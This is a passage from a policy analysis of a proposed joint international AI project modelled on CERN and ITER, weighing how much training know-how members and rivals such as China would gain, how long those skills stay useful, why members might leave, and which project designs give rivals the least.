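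Past experience with AI also partly supports the view that capability spreads slowly. *The network advantage* reports that AI capability has become more geographically concentrated, even though many regions collaborate on research. It warns that subsidies for partnerships between regions could widen the gaps if strong regions benefit most. The study covers regions and patents, whereas leading AI companies rely mostly on trade secrets, so its findings may not apply directly to a joint laboratory. But they are consistent with what happened at CERN, where Spain gained little experimental capacity until it had its own researchers and a national programme.

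Finished models would probably spread quickly and widely, but the ability to train a leading model would spread more slowly, and mainly to countries that already had researchers and chips.

### Years for a patent, months for a model

CERN's suppliers became more likely to file a first patent only three to seven years after their first order. AI changes a great deal in that time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, more than a sixteenfold increase in 13 months. Only one model scored that high, but the next-best models in Anthropic's comparison scored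 about 21%, still eight times the earlier record.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. Since September 2024 the best score Epoch AI has recorded has risen by about 14 points a year. If that pace continued, the rise during the CERN patent lag would be:

14 points a year × 3 to 7 years = 42 to 98 points

The index rose by about 26 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so AI would progress more during even the shortest patent lag than it did between those two models.

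The patent lag, however, measures how long firms took to do something new with what they had learned, while the index measures how fast the technology improves. A fairer comparison for the lag is the time one country's developers take to match another's. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months (range: four to 14) to match the best American ones, according to Epoch AI. The patent lag of 36 to 84 months is five to twelve times that average.

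This ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Chinese developers were already experienced and did much of the research themselves, whereas the CERN suppliers in the patent study had never filed a patent. A country with no AI laboratory would take much longer than seven months to build a leading model, whatever its engineers had learned abroad. But for countries already close to the frontier of AI development, the delay is probably months rather than years.

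### How long would the skills stay useful?

An engineer who spent two years at CERN learning to build superconducting magnets could use most of that knowledge ten years later, while an AI researcher might find a newly learned training method out of date within a year. If competitors catch up in about seven months, a secret method gives its owner an advantage for roughly that long. A member would therefore need people to keep returning from the project, and would gain little from a single group that came home and lost touch.

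Research judgement should stay useful for longer than any single method, because someone who has chosen between many possible experiments and seen which ones still worked at large scale can apply that experience to new methods. It would be the most valuable skill to bring home if people continued to do most of the research.

AI systems are increasingly doing this work themselves. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding agents has risen steeply. If AI matched the top human experts at AI research, a country's progress would depend less on how many good researchers it had and more on how many AI systems it could run as researchers. A few experienced people would still have to set goals and check results, but they would achieve much less in a country with 5% of the world's computing power than in one with 75%.

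Members of a joint AI project would therefore take home skills that were worth more at first than those gained from ITER, but that lost value much sooner. ITER's members can use their skills for as long as someone needs large magnets or vacuum vessels, although the teams may break up between orders.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

China is the most important test of what a rival would gain, because its developers are already close behind the leaders without a joint project. Recent estimates of the gap range from about four to nine months:

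- CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in May 2026.
- Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones on average.
- A Mozilla report in September also estimated four months for China's open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
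- In late November the gap looked likely to widen to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap in different ways. Epoch AI's four-month lag, for example, corresponds to eight points on its index, which would take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

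The gap also changes with each release. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, another combined score, in October 2026. American companies released stronger models in November. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The size of that gap is uncertain, because EconoTimes gives Kimi's score as 46 or 47, while Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, gives 55 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

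A single figure can also hide larger gaps in particular fields. In July, British and American government testers found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was well below the best models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Governments may worry more about that gap than about the average.

### What would membership add?

If a Chinese developer received the weights of the world's best model tomorrow, it would gain about four to nine months of progress, or roughly 5 to 10 points on Epoch AI's index. It would lose that gain as newer models appeared, unless it also learned how to make them. The gain would be larger if the joint project were well ahead of private companies, as Brundage hopes it would be.

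Chips may matter more to China than methods. Ahmed lists American export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, and EconoTimes reported in November that limits on computing power could delay the next model from Z.AI, another Chinese company, until 2027. Smugglers get around some of the controls, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. A joint project might therefore help a Chinese member most by giving it time on the project's computers, which the project could monitor and cut off.

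A middle-sized country without a leading developer can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its engineers can study and adapt the model, but they would learn little about how to train another one from scratch. Such a country would gain most from a joint project by having its own people work on the training and by getting guaranteed access to strong models if companies stopped releasing them.

Countries that are no threat to the leaders today would therefore learn the most from membership. They would become serious rivals only if they also had large amounts of computing power, which the joint project would not necessarily give them for their own programmes.

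### Would members stay or leave?

A government that can build leading models at home has less need of a joint project. It would lose less by leaving, and can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. The opposite argument is that capability at home would make a government less likely to leave, because it would have less reason to fear that another member will walk out and leave it behind. A government with that fear may leave first, or secretly prepare to.

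A simple example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a member values being in a project that survives at 10. If it stays and the project collapses because others leave, it gets a lower value, F, from its own programme. If it leaves first, it gets L, which is higher than F because it starts earlier. Let p be the chance that the project collapses. The member does better by staying if:

10 × (1 − p) + F × p > L

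The values in the table are invented.

| | No skills at home | Skills help most as a fallback | Skills help most in leaving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, project collapses (F) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Leaves first (L) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Expected value of staying if p = 50% | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Better choice if p = 50% | stay | stay | leave |
| Stays as long as p is below | 60% | 75% | 40% |

In the middle column, skills at home raise the value of leaving from 4 to 7. They raise the value of the member's position after a collapse even more, from 0 to 6, so it can accept a higher risk and stay. In the last column, the skills mostly benefit the member that leaves first, so a member with skills leaves at a risk that one without them would accept.

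The risk of collapse also depends on what the other members can do. If they all gain skills, each may expect the others to be more willing to leave. If this raised p from 50% to 80%, the member with the good fallback would leave too, because it accepts a risk of at most 75%.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with strong AI could make competition between states less dangerous, because each state would lose less by falling behind. Countries' own AI capability can also help them get into a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that America's allies would prefer to join an American-led project, but that if the United States excluded them, they might build one together. Withholding their resources from the American project would slow it relative to China's. The threat works only if the allies could plausibly succeed, and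 the paper acknowledges that an alternative project would face challenges to its credibility.

CERN and ITER provide no evidence that capable members leave. China is building its own fusion reactors while remaining in ITER. Spain left CERN because of the cost, when it had very little experimental capacity. But no ITER member expects a lead of a few months in fusion to give it lasting power over the others, whereas some governments may believe this about AI, which would make leaving first more tempting.

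A project's membership terms could entitle each member to the latest weights if the project collapsed, but not if that member left. This would raise F without raising L. The project would have to store the weights where no single member could reach them, because it could not take back a copy that a member already held.

### Which design would help rivals least?

| Design | What a rival could take home | How long it would be useful |
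|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | methods for checking and testing AI, some of which also improve it | varies |
| Shared access to a finished model | use of the model, outputs to train on, perhaps the weights | months, until newer models appear |
| Joint training of leading models | training methods, research judgement and experience with large systems | longest, if the country has enough chips |

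Joint safety research would probably give rivals the least, although this depends on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues assess whether cooperation on each subject would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one rival more than the other, expose other national secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They consider two areas relatively suitable for rivals such as the United States and China: verification, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents. Both mostly involve information that each side already has or can agree to reveal.

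They are more cautious about testing what models can do, because the methods testers use to get a model's best performance can also improve the model. Telling a model to think step by step, for example, raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems. Safety training can have the same effect, because when developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it behave better, the model also becomes more useful.

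Researchers also need access to the models they study. Ho and colleagues wrote that a safety project modelled on CERN and ITER might let participants copy a model's weights or work out how its developers had trained it. They noted that many tests need only remote access, and that researchers who must look inside a model can often use an older one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warned that companies might do less of their own safety research if a joint project did it for them. It recommended careful limits on membership and strong information security.

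Shared access to a finished model would spread useful AI quickly but teach members little about making it. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would do much for poorer countries, which would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that could use the technology. A strong rival would have fewer such problems, so it could use the model at once and try to distil it. This design might therefore help a rival more than the countries it was meant for.

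Training models jointly would teach members the most. Bucknall and colleagues argue that shared computers would make it harder for a rival to build up a dangerous lead unnoticed, because everyone would use the same system. But a project can't monitor what its staff do after they go home. Joint training would help a member without a leading developer to create one, and it would also give a rival the most lasting help. If a project trained leading models, its choice of members would therefore matter more than any of its rules about sharing.
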